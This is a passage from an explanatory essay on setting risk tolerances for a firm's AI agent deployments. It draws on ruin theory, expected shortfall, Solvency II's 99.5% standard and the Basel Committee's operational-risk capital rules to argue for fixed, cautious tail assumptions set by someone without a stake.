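| Expected deficit at ruin | $2,000 | $78,000 | A |
| Expected net benefit, counting all harm | $188,000 | $220,000 | B |
| Expected net benefit to the firm alone | $190,000 | $298,000 | B |

Value at risk is the smallest amount that losses have at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. For B it is zero, because the $20 million loss is rarer than one in 100. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes. For B, the $20 million loss occurs in two fifths of those outcomes, so the average is $8 million.

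The expected deficit at ruin is the probability of ruin multiplied by the average amount by which losses exceed the reserve when ruin occurs. It belongs to a family of measures that Hans Gerber and Elias Shiu introduced in 1998. Each measure is the expected value of a penalty for ruin, discounted for time. The penalty can depend on the surplus just before ruin and the deficit just after it. Without discounting, a penalty of 1 for every ruin gives the probability of ruin, ψ(u), and a penalty equal to the deficit gives the expected deficit. A firm can therefore use ruin theory and still count a $1 billion shortfall as worse than a $1 shortfall.

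A 1% limit on the probability of ruin would forbid A and allow B, although B could leave $19.5 million unpaid and A only $100,000. B also has the higher expected net benefit, by $32,000 if we count all harm. On average, though, the firm is $108,000 better off with B than with A, while the people it cannot repay are $76,000 worse off.

Estimating expected shortfall or the expected deficit requires better knowledge of the tail, which firms lack. For power-law losses, expected shortfall far out in the tail is about α/(α − 1) times the value at risk, or 1.7 times for α = 2.5 and 3 times for α = 1.5. Over an unlimited period, the expected deficit at ruin is infinite if α is 2 or less, so any lifetime limit on it would forbid all unattended work. The expected deficit is more useful over a fixed period, with a believable cap on losses. A firm could reasonably keep its tolerance for ruin and add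 a yearly limit on the expected deficit. If it set these at 1% and $5,000 respectively, it would reject both deployments as they stand and look for a way to cap B's loss.

### How to choose a tolerance

A tolerance of 1% is a convention unless the firm has compared it with the cost of ruin. With exponential losses, raising the firm's volume from 40,000 to 45,000 tasks a year raises its lifetime probability of ruin from 0.54% to 7.4%. If each extra task is worth $28, the firm gains $140,000 a year. If ruin would destroy a company worth $20 million, the added risk costs about $1.4 million, or ten years of those gains. If ruin would only empty an internal fund and disrupt work, costing $200,000, the added risk costs about $14,000, which the gains cover in about five weeks. This comparison overstates the cost of ruin somewhat, because ruin may be many years away.

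The value of reducing the risk from agents also depends on the firm's other risks. If the firm already has a 5% chance each year of failing for ordinary business reasons, reducing the risk from agents from 0.1% to 0.01% will hardly change its chance of survival, and the money spent on that reduction might do more good elsewhere.

The tolerance must also cover the whole firm. If 20 departments each accept an independent 0.1% chance of a loss that would ruin the company, the total chance is about 2%. Stefánsson mentions a similar problem in chemical regulation, where a precautionary rule can approve every chemical separately and still reject the full set. Value at risk also has this weakness. If two independent deployments each have a 0.6% chance of losing $1 million, each has a 99% value at risk of zero, but their combined 99% value at risk is $1 million.

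### What Solvency II's 99.5% means

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, sets their tolerance for them. Since 2016 it has required them to hold enough capital to cover a one-year value at risk at 99.5%. An insurer that holds exactly this amount has about a 0.5% chance of losing more than its capital over the next year. The calculation covers claims, changes in the estimated cost of future claims, and falls in the value of investments.

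A 0.5% risk of failure each year is very different from a 0.5% lifetime probability of ruin. An insurer that returned to the minimum at the start of every year, with an independent 0.5% risk each year, would have a 4.9% chance of failing within ten years and a 39% chance within a century. Solvency II also uses the insurer's position at the end of the year, while the ruin calculation counts any time the surplus falls below zero.

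For the firm with $500,000 and exponential losses, a 0.5% tolerance over one year gives a budget of about 100,800 tasks. That is about twice the break-even volume and well over twice the 40,800 tasks allowed by a 1% lifetime tolerance, even though 0.5% looks stricter.

The one-year standard is safer for insurers because supervisors can act long before the capital is gone. An insurer that falls below the requirement has to produce a recovery plan within two months. If it falls below a second, lower minimum and cannot recover quickly, it loses its licence. A firm that adopts 99.5% without anyone who can demand more money or stop the agents lacks this protection.

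### Why banks lost their own models

Banks tried to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against errors, fraud and system failures, under a still stricter standard. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) sets out the rules, which date from a 2004 international agreement. A bank had to estimate the 99.9th percentile of its losses over one year, the level that annual losses should exceed only once in 1,000 years. It also needed at least five years of internal loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach.

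Banks filled the gap between five years and 1,000 by combining data on their own losses with data on other banks' losses, expert scenarios and measures of their controls. The Basel Committee acknowledged that loss data alone could give unreliable estimates when the loss distribution had a heavy tail and few losses had been recorded. It let each bank choose its distributions and how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

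Small differences in the assumed tail produce large differences in estimated cost at such high percentiles. At 25,000 tasks a year, the firm in the running example averages 2.5 incidents a year. The largest incident of the year alone has a 99th-percentile cost of about $240,000 for α = 2.5 and $390,000 for α = 1.5. At the 99.9th percentile, the figures are about $660,000 and $1.8 million, so two honest analysts with the same short record could disagree by almost a factor of three.

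In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed abolishing these models in its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk*. It blamed their complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare and weakened confidence in their reported capital. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, also noted in a summary of the wider reforms that banks have an incentive to understate risks when their own models set their minimum capital. The Committee adopted a replacement in December 2017.

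The new formula starts with a measure of the bank's income. As the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* explains, the basic charge is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of the rest. For a bank with €35 billion, that comes to €5.37 billion. A multiplier then adjusts the charge by comparing it with 15 times the bank's average yearly losses over ten years:

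multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly losses ÷ basic charge)^0.8)

If this bank loses €358 million a year on average, the multiplier is 1. If its losses double, the multiplier rises to only 1.24, and with no losses it falls to 0.54. For banks with an income measure of €1 billion or less, past losses normally have no effect.

This formula is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but crude. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, 2016) tested the version proposed in 2016 and found that it didn't respond properly when a bank's risk changed. The Committee revised the formula before adopting it, but the final version still uses average losses. Two banks with the same income and average losses therefore hold the same capital, even if one has steady small losses and the other a rare enormous one.

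Firms that use AI agents face the same temptation as the banks. A manager who assumes exponential losses gets a budget of 40,800 tasks, while one who assumes a power law with α = 1.5 gets 3,300. Twenty past incidents will often fit either assumption, so the department that wants more autonomy should not choose the distribution. Someone without a stake could set the tail index, the loss caps and the tolerance for all departments, and let each department's losses change its budget only gradually.

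A firm is better off keeping a model that distinguishes roles and permissions, with fixed and cautious assumptions about the tail, than copying the bank formula. Regulators needed a rule that could compare thousands of banks, whereas a firm has to distinguish a drafting agent from one that can delete a database, a difference that cannot be measured by income. New permissions can also raise the risk overnight, long before they affect a ten-year average. The firm also has little reason to aim for 99.9%, because it cannot tell from its records whether it has reached that level.
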